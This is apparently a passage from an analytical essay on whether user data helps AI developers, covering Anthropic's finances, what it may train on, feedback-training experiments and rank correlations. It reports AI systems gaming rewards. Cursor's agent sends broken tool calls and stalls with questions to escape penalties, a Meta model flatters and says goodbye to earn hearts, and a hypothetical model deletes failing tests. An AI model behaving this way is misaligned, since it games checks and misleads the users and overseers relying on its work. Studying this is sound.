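Most of the usage-based revenue comes from organisations that pay per token, either directly or through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those marketplaces accounted for about 48% of all revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions include individual plans (Pro and Max) and organisation plans (Team and Enterprise). Anthropic doesn't report the two separately, so the exact share from individual subscribers is unknown, but it was less than a fifth of revenue and possibly much less. Revenue understates how many ordinary people use Claude, since some use it for free.

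More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the 12 months to the end of September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026). An amended filing on 2 November put third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Those five customers must therefore have paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months.

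Programmers use Claude far more heavily than office workers do. In the third quarter of 2026, employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each Enterprise user who didn't use Claude Code. They paid about 20 times as much for each user in the top 5% of those who did. This pattern resembles the hypothetical Developer B, which had few customers who each did many more tasks.

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, about an eighth of Anthropic's annualized revenue that quarter. Programming must account for more than an eighth of Claude's use, because other companies also sell coding tools that call Claude through the API.

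### What Anthropic may train on

Anthropic's terms prevent it from training on most of this work. If the company could train on all of it, it would have one of the best collections of agent traces in the world.

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. It may now train on them unless they opt out, as Wheeler explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a choice for users and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. Emarketer objected that the new default put the burden on users.

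The rules depend on the kind of account:

- Anthropic may train on new or resumed chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans, and on Claude Code sessions from the same accounts. It keeps this material for up to five years.
- If people on those plans switch training off, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days, as it did before. It also promises not to use a deleted conversation for future training.
- The change doesn't apply to business, government and education plans or to the API, including API use through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude those customers' content from training.

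At least four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue therefore seems to come from use that it has promised not to train on. Anthropic's main business doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument about programmers, in which companies pay for a coding agent and their engineers' work is used to train the next model. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so this conclusion assumes that Anthropic keeps to its terms.

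The exception for individual accounts could still matter a great deal. If individuals supplied only a quarter of the $789 million in subscriptions in 2025, and all of them paid $200 a month, the price of the most expensive version of Max, that would equal about 82,000 full-year subscribers. The cautious version of the estimate made for Cursor implies that 53,000 programmers could produce a trillion tokens of coding records in a year. If two-thirds of the 82,000 subscribers used Claude Code heavily and left training on, Anthropic could collect that much from individual accounts alone.

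Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four months after the October deadline, too soon to have used more than a small part of those records. Earlier models had only the chats that people had volunteered. Anthropic said it expected the new data to improve Claude's "coding, analysis, and reasoning", but it hasn't published a measurement of the effect. If the records were important, Anthropic's advantage in programming should have grown after they became available, during 2026.

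xAI offers a useful comparison, because it did train on the work of Cursor's customers. Grok 4.7 nevertheless trailed Claude Fable 5.1 even on Cursor's own test. The two companies also differ in their researchers and methods, but possession of professional coding records clearly wasn't enough to beat a rival that had promised to leave most of its own customers' records alone.

### Learning from customers without their records

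Professional customers can teach a developer a lot without supplying any training data. Suppose a bank complains that Claude, when asked to fix a program that fails a test, sometimes deletes the test. Anthropic's engineers could reproduce the fault in software they wrote themselves, build a few thousand repair tasks in which deleting the test earns no reward, and train the next model on those. The bank's complaint would have improved the model without the bank's code ever entering the training data. A consumer who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot is much less likely to send in such a precise report.

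A developer can also learn from aggregate data, such as how often people interrupt an agent, which commands return errors, or how long a job runs before somebody has to step in. A sudden rise in interruptions after an update would be a warning, even if nobody at the company read customers' code.

Spending is another statistic of this kind. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The figure excludes individual subscribers. A company that pays for every token has a reason to stop when the work is poor, so flattery is less likely to increase its spending than to earn a thumbs-up. But a customer also spends more when it gives Claude to more of its staff, and Anthropic can't learn from the total which skill to improve.

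This reading would explain how Anthropic could benefit from programmers while keeping its promises to their employers. It is hard to test, though, because every large developer receives complaints and counts errors. OpenAI has 2.5 million business customers. To gain an advantage this way, Anthropic would have to receive more professional feedback than other developers or make better use of it.

Claude's strengths match its customers' work, since its recent models have beaten GPT-6 Astra in software engineering but not in mathematics or research-level physics. However, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it organises its research priorities around business use, so it would probably have built many coding problems for its models even without customer complaints.

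Some customers also train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which can help rivals catch up with Anthropic. Fried reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its terms or policies. Some outside experts believe that much of this activity was distillation.

### Anthropic's own staff

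Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and its promises to customers don't limit what it can learn from those employees. The company owns the code they write with Claude and can see whether a change was still in use or had caused problems a month later. An engineer who finds a fault in the model can describe it to the people who train it.

Staff use could supply a useful amount of training data. By the lowest estimate made for Cursor, a tenth of Anthropic's workforce could produce a trillion tokens of coding records in a year, but by the cautious estimate, that would take a workforce ten times the size of Anthropic's. Google and Meta also employ far more engineers than Anthropic, so staff size can't explain Anthropic's lead.

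Staff use may matter more because it speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from a chatbot, and later let agents edit whole files. Agents can now run code and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025.

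Agents can write long programs that add little, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. But if better models help researchers run more good experiments, and those experiments lead to better models, Anthropic has a feedback loop that does not depend on public users. The company calls the possible last stage, in which Claude builds and trains its own successors, "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's own claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

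In the November amendment, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic has judged that no existing model crosses the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had previously noticed large increases in its research speed only after they had happened.

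IT之家 points out that sceptics may read such statements as advertising. Anthropic has a reason to be careful, since a company can be sued for misleading investors, but a forecast about models that don't exist yet is difficult to prove wrong. Its admission about the past is more telling than the forecast. If Anthropic was slow to notice that its own research had sped up, outsiders who see only released models and their scores have little chance of measuring the effect.

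An internal loop of this kind could produce the private lead that Cotra worried about, but it would improve some skills more than others. Anthropic's staff write code and run experiments all day, and a program can often check the results. Claude would get little practice inside the company at admitting patients to hospital or settling insurance claims, because the staff don't do such work, and Narayanan expects learning in these areas to depend on real organisations.

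The loop would also need a lot of computing power. Anthropic says it does not have enough computers to meet customers' demand for Claude. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on computing under expensive short-term contracts, and payments from customers help cover that cost.

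## Experiments that trained models on user feedback

Rankings can't separate the effect of user data from the effects of chips and researchers, but an experiment can compare a model trained on user feedback with a version trained without it. Companies and universities have published several such experiments since 2025, mostly on models much weaker than the top-ranked ones.

A model trained this way may improve on the product's own measure, such as how often people accept its suggestions, without improving on general tests like those in the Intelligence Index. It can also get worse through reward hacking, where it raises its training score without doing what the developer wanted.

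### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

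0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training pushes the model to show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and show nothing when it is below. The mathematics only works with suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, records how people respond and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

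The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. Programmers therefore got roughly as much useful code as before and had to dismiss far fewer bad suggestions. They would surely notice the difference, but it is little evidence that the new model could write code that the old one could not.

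When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the model doesn't learn what they wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that recovers this information from the programmer's later edits. The system records where the cursor was when the model made a suggestion, waits until the programmer has finished with that part of the file, and treats the code left there as the right answer. Another language model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion. If the model proposed "price * tax" and the programmer ended up with "price * (1 + tax)", the second version becomes the training example.

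Dong and colleagues trained a model on the work of Tencent Cloud's developers, and the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model also did better with programmers outside that group, so it had learned more than just Tencent Cloud's habits.

Developers can also train a code-completion model without this kind of feedback. GitHub refined the comparable model in its Copilot assistant with an automatic grader, which scored suggestions on a much larger set of unlabelled code.

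### Training on live programming sessions

Cursor later applied its method to its coding agent, Composer. It trains Composer mainly in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than its user. They therefore added training on live traffic. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the model passes, customers get it about five hours after the round began.

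Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. The model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the wait for an answer fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains for so much data, and Cursor's post gives no scores on general benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say progress requires large batches, which would make the method hard to use on a product with few users.

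Composer also found two ways to cheat:

- Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then escaped the penalty. Cursor began to count them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The share of sessions with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

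Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real customers than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This is true only if the reward reflects their complaints. In both cases it didn't, and Cursor's engineers had to fix the reward by hand.

Training on an objective outcome, such as a purchase, still mainly improves the behavior that the outcome measures. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on customers' purchases mainly improved an agent's recommendations, while training on what customers said during the conversation mainly improved its replies.

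### The heart button on Meta AI

Programmers accept or reject code as part of their work, but most chatbot users never rate an answer. On Meta AI, users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues tested the effects of training on these hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using Meta AI.

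The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

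| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to hostile test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The product's own measure rose, but helpfulness fell, as scored by a reward model trained on paid experts' judgements. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, including the first. Messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation.

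The goodbyes were the most visible hack, but they can't explain most of the increase in hearts. Per million messages, the third version got about 280 more hearts than the first and sent about 21,000 more messages with "bye". If each of those messages was twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, they would have added only about 21 hearts. The rest probably came from the cheerful tone that Han and colleagues saw throughout. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The researchers also found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

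Because this signal is so rare, even a million messages per version give an imprecise estimate. The 9.7% gain had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

### How a million messages can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how a plentiful signal can still be weak. A developer compares a careful version of its chatbot with a breezy one. One message in ten is personal chat, where people often give hearts and prefer the breezy version. The rest are factual questions, which the careful version answers correctly 80% of the time and the breezy one 70%. People give a heart to 5 in 10,000 right answers and 3 in 10,000 wrong ones. These rates are close because people can't always tell whether an answer is right. The numbers are invented, but the overall rate of hearts is close to Meta's one in 1,000.

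| Per million messages | Careful version | Breezy version |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts in 100,000 personal chats | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers to 900,000 factual questions | 720,000 | 630,000 |
| Hearts for right answers | 360 | 315 |
| Hearts for wrong answers | 54 | 81 |
| All hearts | 1,014 | 1,296 |

The version with the breezier style comes out 28% ahead on user feedback, although it gives 90,000 more wrong answers. People who chat for company send a tenth of the messages but account for more than half of the hearts, so their preferences determine how the model behaves for everyone else.

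Having more users does not correct the bias, as was also the case with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. With 100 million messages per version, the breezy version still wins by 28%.

The ratings contain some information about accuracy. On factual questions alone, the careful version gets 414 hearts to 396. That gap of 18 is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 28, so a million messages are too few to detect it. With 100 million, the gap would be 1,800 and the chance variation only about 285. A huge audience would help a developer that analyzed factual questions separately. But the developer could also detect the ten-point difference in accuracy almost as reliably by paying experts to check 1,000 answers from each version.

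### Training for engagement

Meta's later work relied less on user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, sampled conversations from the product, and had trained annotators compare possible responses. It used those comparisons as the main reward. It used predictions of whether a user would keep talking or give a thumbs-up only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

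Nie and colleagues explain that they kept users' signals out of the reinforcement learning because a reward based on thumbs-up ratings would teach a model to skip clarifying questions and add flattery. People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a good one, and save it for the final answer. They also tend to give one as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night.

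Meta released eight of the versions to the public and tested each for a week against the one in use. Seven raised engagement. Version 14, one of the best, increased how regularly people used the characters by 8.8% and how much those people used them by 11.2%. Some of the progress came from new features. Adding image generation to version 9, for example, raised the first measure by 1.7%.

People used Meta's characters 2.9% less with version 12, even though Meta's reward model had scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, a far higher win rate than usual. Version 12 had also begun to put emojis throughout its answers. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting the reward.

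General ability fell while Meta was training for engagement. These are percentage scores for version 7 and for the Llama model it came from.

| Test | Llama | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 86.0 | 66.6 |

These scores fell even though Meta had mixed some of Llama's own training examples back in to protect them. The losses came from training the model to be enjoyable to talk to, which a developer would also be doing if it trained on the approval of casual users. Data from a mass audience can't explain them, because version 7 was the last version before the public launch and Meta had developed it mainly with annotators and internal testers.

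### What people write back

A written reply such as "I asked for a table" gives much more information than a heart, and users often write such replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 26.5% of users' messages retried a request with feedback on the last answer, while 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

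Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used these replies to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model rewrote each unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply, and the researchers then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training also used a short summary of each user's tastes. As a control, they trained another copy in the same way on rewrites generated without the reply or the first answer. AI judges scored all the results.

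| Test | Before training | Rewrites without the reply | Rewrites using the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the tastes and requests of WildChat users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The control also achieved most of the large gains over the untrained model. The users' replies added 5.7 points on the test built around those users and about one point or less on the general tests. Jin and colleagues also tried a reward that accounted for each user's tastes. It beat an otherwise similar reward without that information by 8.3 points on personalisation and 0.9 on AlpacaEval, but did not beat it on Arena-Hard.

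They also found that raw replies were of little use without filtering. When they trained on all the rewrites, the model gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the general ones. When reward models first filtered out the poor examples, it gained 23.4 and 17.7. Much of the judgement about which examples were worth learning from therefore came from the reward models.

The experiment also raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, which would be more relevant to a developer's rank. But the users in that part were simulated. They pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions to math problems, using errors that human annotators had already marked. Real users who ask for help with a problem usually don't know which step is wrong.

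Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, obtained worse results from similar material. They trained two small models to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote to 20,000 prompts at a time. The table gives the results for prompts from WildChat on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

| Training examples | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
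|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took account of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Models trained using the complaints scored best on the easy test but worst among the trained models on the hard one, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely. Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a form of distillation that needs no user feedback.

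Praise was an even worse guide. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from LMArena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its rules, and users were praising it for complying.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback improves answers but AI judges often fail to recognize the improvement. They asked two models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the stronger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it, while the weaker model went from 26% to 53%. They then asked an AI judge to choose between the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the comment had fixed the problem. The judge picked the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker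 one.

This is a serious objection to tests such as AlpacaEval and WildBench, which depend on AI judges and may understate what models can learn from users. It applies less to tests with fixed answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared revisions of single answers and did not train a model on the feedback. On real conversations, their automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator. But they found the same pattern when they planted known errors in good answers, where the check was much more reliable. In both settings, the stronger model gained less from the comments because it could already find more of its own mistakes. If that trend continues, users' corrections will help the leading developers least.

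The best result on general tests comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method uses the model itself to interpret the reply. For each token in its answer, the model calculates how probable that token was originally and how probable it would have been if the model had already seen what the user wrote next. The training signal is

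A = log(probability after seeing the reply / probability before)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted one word. The model might have given the comma after "Yes" a probability of 60% before the complaint and 6% after it. Then A is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing, so irrelevant replies do little harm.

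Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with fixed answers. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7%, its MMLU-Pro score was nearly unchanged at 62.4%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 points on the difficult requests.

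Real users' replies can therefore improve a model's scores on general tests, by a point or two in this experiment. The gain didn't come from copying the ChatGPT answers in the conversations. Training the smaller Qwen model to imitate them halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because many of the answers came from older and weaker models.

### What more data adds

Several of these experiments varied the amount, variety or age of the data on a relatively small scale. None compared an audience of millions with one of hundreds of millions, the comparison that would settle whether the number of users matters.

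The most favourable evidence for data volume comes from Tencent, where Dong and colleagues report that code completion improved with more data and did not level off. As with clicks on search results, however, each additional example can still help less than the one before. If every doubling of the data added one percentage point to the acceptance rate, having a hundred times as much data would add less than seven points.

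The variety of users matters as well as the amount of data. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations with 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from 10 people, and the larger group gave better results. This supports having many users, but almost any product on sale has more than 1,268 users.

The age of the data had a large effect in Meta's work on AI characters. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from recent conversations and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, people used the copy trained on recent prompts 10.6% more than the other. The reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to mid-November 2024 correctly predicted 61.9% of the choices in a batch from late December. Adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on held-out examples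 from it to 74.2%. On a batch from September, three further rounds of data raised accuracy only from 72.5% to 74.2%.

These results suggest that μ, the rate of loss in the equation D = ηQ/μ, is high, so years of stored conversations give a company little advantage.

The number of fresh ratings a developer needs depends on when extra ones stop helping, which Han and colleagues tested on a public set of labelled answers. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a chatbot's users rate one answer at a time, which is less informative. The disadvantage of single ratings shrank as the number of examples grew and was marginal above 100,000.

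Meta used about 100,000 hearts for its own reward model. At one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting them takes 100 million messages. Google estimates that Meta AI receives 200 million queries a day, so it would need about half a day. A chatbot with a hundredth of that traffic would need about 50 days.

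## The developers side by side

The only evidence at the scale of hundreds of millions of users comes from comparing the developers themselves. The table covers eight of them in November 2026, the latest month with reliable scores on a single version of the Intelligence Index (version 5). The user counts are older and come from different months because companies choose when to publish them.

| Developer | Chatbot users | Platform reach | Best Index score | Place among the eight |
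|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no worldwide count; 14.4% of US daily app users (Apptopia, August 2026) | same | 65 | 1st |
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly (OpenAI, September 2026) | same | 62 | 2nd |
| Google | 650 million monthly (Google, autumn 2025), later approaching 1 billion | at least 1.5 billion (court testimony, spring 2025) | 61 | 3rd |
| Moonshot | 10–100 million monthly (Xsignal, June 2026) | same | 46 | 4th |
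| Meta | 1 billion monthly (Meta, May 2025) | 3.6 billion daily (Meta, July 2026) | 44 | 5th |
| xAI | 117 million monthly (SpaceX, March 2026) | 550 million monthly (SpaceX, March 2026) | 35 | 6th |
| DeepSeek | 165 million monthly (Xsignal, June 2026) | same | 33 | 7th |
| ByteDance | 528 million monthly (Xsignal, June 2026) | over 1 billion monthly on Douyin alone (no month given) | no score | unknown |

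Google's score is for a model from mid-November, described in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's score of 62 is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gained five points over the 57 that Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the earlier model. Moonshot's score dates from late October. Meta's score is for Muse Wonder, because Muse Wonder Full, which may be better, has no published score on this version.

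ByteDance has no score. The chart on Artificial Analysis' page for Claude Fable 5.2 shows models from 16 developers, but none from ByteDance or Baidu. The table still includes ByteDance because its audience is so large, but leaves out Baidu because neither its audience nor its score is known well enough to place it.

The same two models top Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

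### Two rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a developer's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of developers.

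Some of the ranks are judgement calls. Meta AI ranks ahead of Gemini because its figure of a billion users dates from 2025 and its daily use has grown since. Claude probably has more users than Kimi, but nobody has published a count. Google ranks first on platform reach because the 1.5 billion figure covers only users of one feature of its search engine, and ByteDance ranks ahead of OpenAI because TikTok's audience adds to Douyin's. ByteDance's score is placed last for now.

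| Developer | Rank by score | Rank by chatbot users | d² | Rank by platform reach | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Moonshot | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| ByteDance | 8 (assumed) | 4 | 16 | 3 | 25 |
| Sum | | | 82 | | 96 |

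With eight developers, n(n² − 1) is 8 × 63, or 504. For chatbot users,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 82)/504 = 1 − 492/504 ≈ 0.02

and for platform reach,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 96)/504 = 1 − 576/504 ≈ −0.14

Both values of ρ are close to zero, far from the critical value of 0.738 in either direction. Statisticians use that critical value for eight cases because randomly shuffled ranks would produce a ρ at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time.

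Resolving the doubtful ranks would not raise the correlation between score and chatbot users to 0.738. Moving ByteDance anywhere from fourth to eighth by score leaves the correlation between 0.02 and 0.14. If every doubtful case favored the data feedback loop, ρ would be 0.69. In that scenario, Gemini has more users than Meta AI, Claude has more than Grok or DeepSeek, Grok has overtaken DeepSeek, Muse Wonder Full beats Kimi, and ByteDance comes just behind Meta. If every case went the other way, ρ would be −0.05.

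But a correlation near zero among eight companies is very weak evidence that there is no relationship. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, which includes both a strong benefit and a strong handicap. If the true correlation were 0.5, an important effect, a sample of eight would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 29 developers, more than there are near the frontier. The eight also aren't independent, since they hire one another's researchers, read one another's papers and in some cases may train on one another's outputs.

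Anthropic also strongly influences the result, accounting for 36 of the 82 points in the sum for chatbot users. Without it, ρ rises to 0.43 among the remaining seven developers.

Ranks also hide the 15-point drop in score between Google in third place and Moonshot in fourth. Two of the three developers above that gap have very large chatbot audiences, which is some evidence for the loop. But Meta, whose audience is about as large, is below the gap, and Anthropic leads with a much smaller one.

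### Other dates and other judges

In an earlier ranking, from early September 2026 and based on an older version of the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, followed by Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z AI and Google (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If Z AI is left out, DeepSeek is placed seventh and ByteDance is again placed last, the correlation between this ranking and chatbot users is about 0.1. The relationship stayed close to zero even though Google rose well up the table and Meta slipped between September and November.

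January 2025 is harder to reconstruct. Before DeepSeek's surge late that month, the order of three audiences is fairly clear: OpenAI's was the largest, then Anthropic's, then DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's reports give results for all three developers on the same four tests. On graduate-level science, OpenAI's o1 came first, DeepSeek's R1 second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so

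ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5

DeepSeek came first on both mathematics tests, and Anthropic came first on software repairs. The squared rank differences add up to 6 on all three, which gives a ρ of −0.5. The sign of the correlation depends on the test. With three developers, even perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six, so no result could have been statistically significant.

The size of the audience gap is more informative than the order. ChatGPT had just under 400 million weekly users that January, while DeepSeek's website had averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December. Even if every visit had come from a different person, ChatGPT would have had about 190 times as many weekly users, even though R1 roughly matched its model on three of four tests.

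If users teach a model style more than problem-solving, their influence should be easier to see in rankings based on people's votes, such as LMArena. DeepSeek had about 127 million monthly users in March 2026, according to QuestMobile, but at least seven developers ranked above it on LMArena, according to Stanford HAI. Of the developers in the table, only OpenAI, Google, Meta, ByteDance and possibly Alibaba had more chatbot users. At least two of the seven therefore probably had fewer users than DeepSeek.

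Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI, which has the largest audience, also leads a test in which human graders judge interactive 3D scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra has 1,318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,271, so on the usual Elo scale OpenAI's model should win about 57% of direct comparisons. OpenAI probably did not get this lead from ChatGPT's users, because few of them ask for such scenes.

Presentation is closer to what ordinary users can judge, but Google's presentation scores rose far too quickly for its user base to be the cause. AA-Briefcase, the Index's test of long office projects, has a separate score for how well the model presents its work. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,598, up 293 points on Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon took the lead with 1,771. Google released four models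 in seven weeks, and Gemini's user base cannot have changed much in that time. Google may have used feedback it had collected earlier, but then the scores rose because Google decided to use that feedback, which it could have done years before.

### Microsoft, Apple and Amazon

A table of AI developers leaves out companies that had many users but did not produce a leading model. Apple has more than two billion devices in use, Microsoft's Windows runs on more than a billion computers, and Amazon has hundreds of millions of shoppers. All three companies have trained language models, but none is among the 16 developers on Artificial Analysis' November chart. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, Apple chose Google's Gemini for a new version of Siri, and Amazon invested heavily in Anthropic.

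Leaving out Apple, Microsoft and Amazon creates a selection problem, because they would be among the companies most likely to have capable models if platform reach produced them. If Apple ranked just after Meta by reach, Microsoft just after ByteDance and Amazon just after OpenAI, and all three tied for last by score, the correlation between reach and score would fall from −0.14 to about −0.2.

That is a small change, and the companies' failure to lead has other possible explanations. Apple has long restricted what it collects from customers, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models without having to match them. The three cases show that reach alone isn't enough to put a company in the lead, but they can't show whether it helps a company that is determined to build the best model.

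Adding companies from the other end of the market would have a much larger effect. Take the original eight and add five hypothetical start-ups with fewer users than any of them and weaker models than any of them, in no particular order among themselves. The typical sum of squared differences for chatbot users rises from 82 to 102, but n(n² − 1) rises from 504 to 2,184:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 102)/2,184 ≈ 0.72

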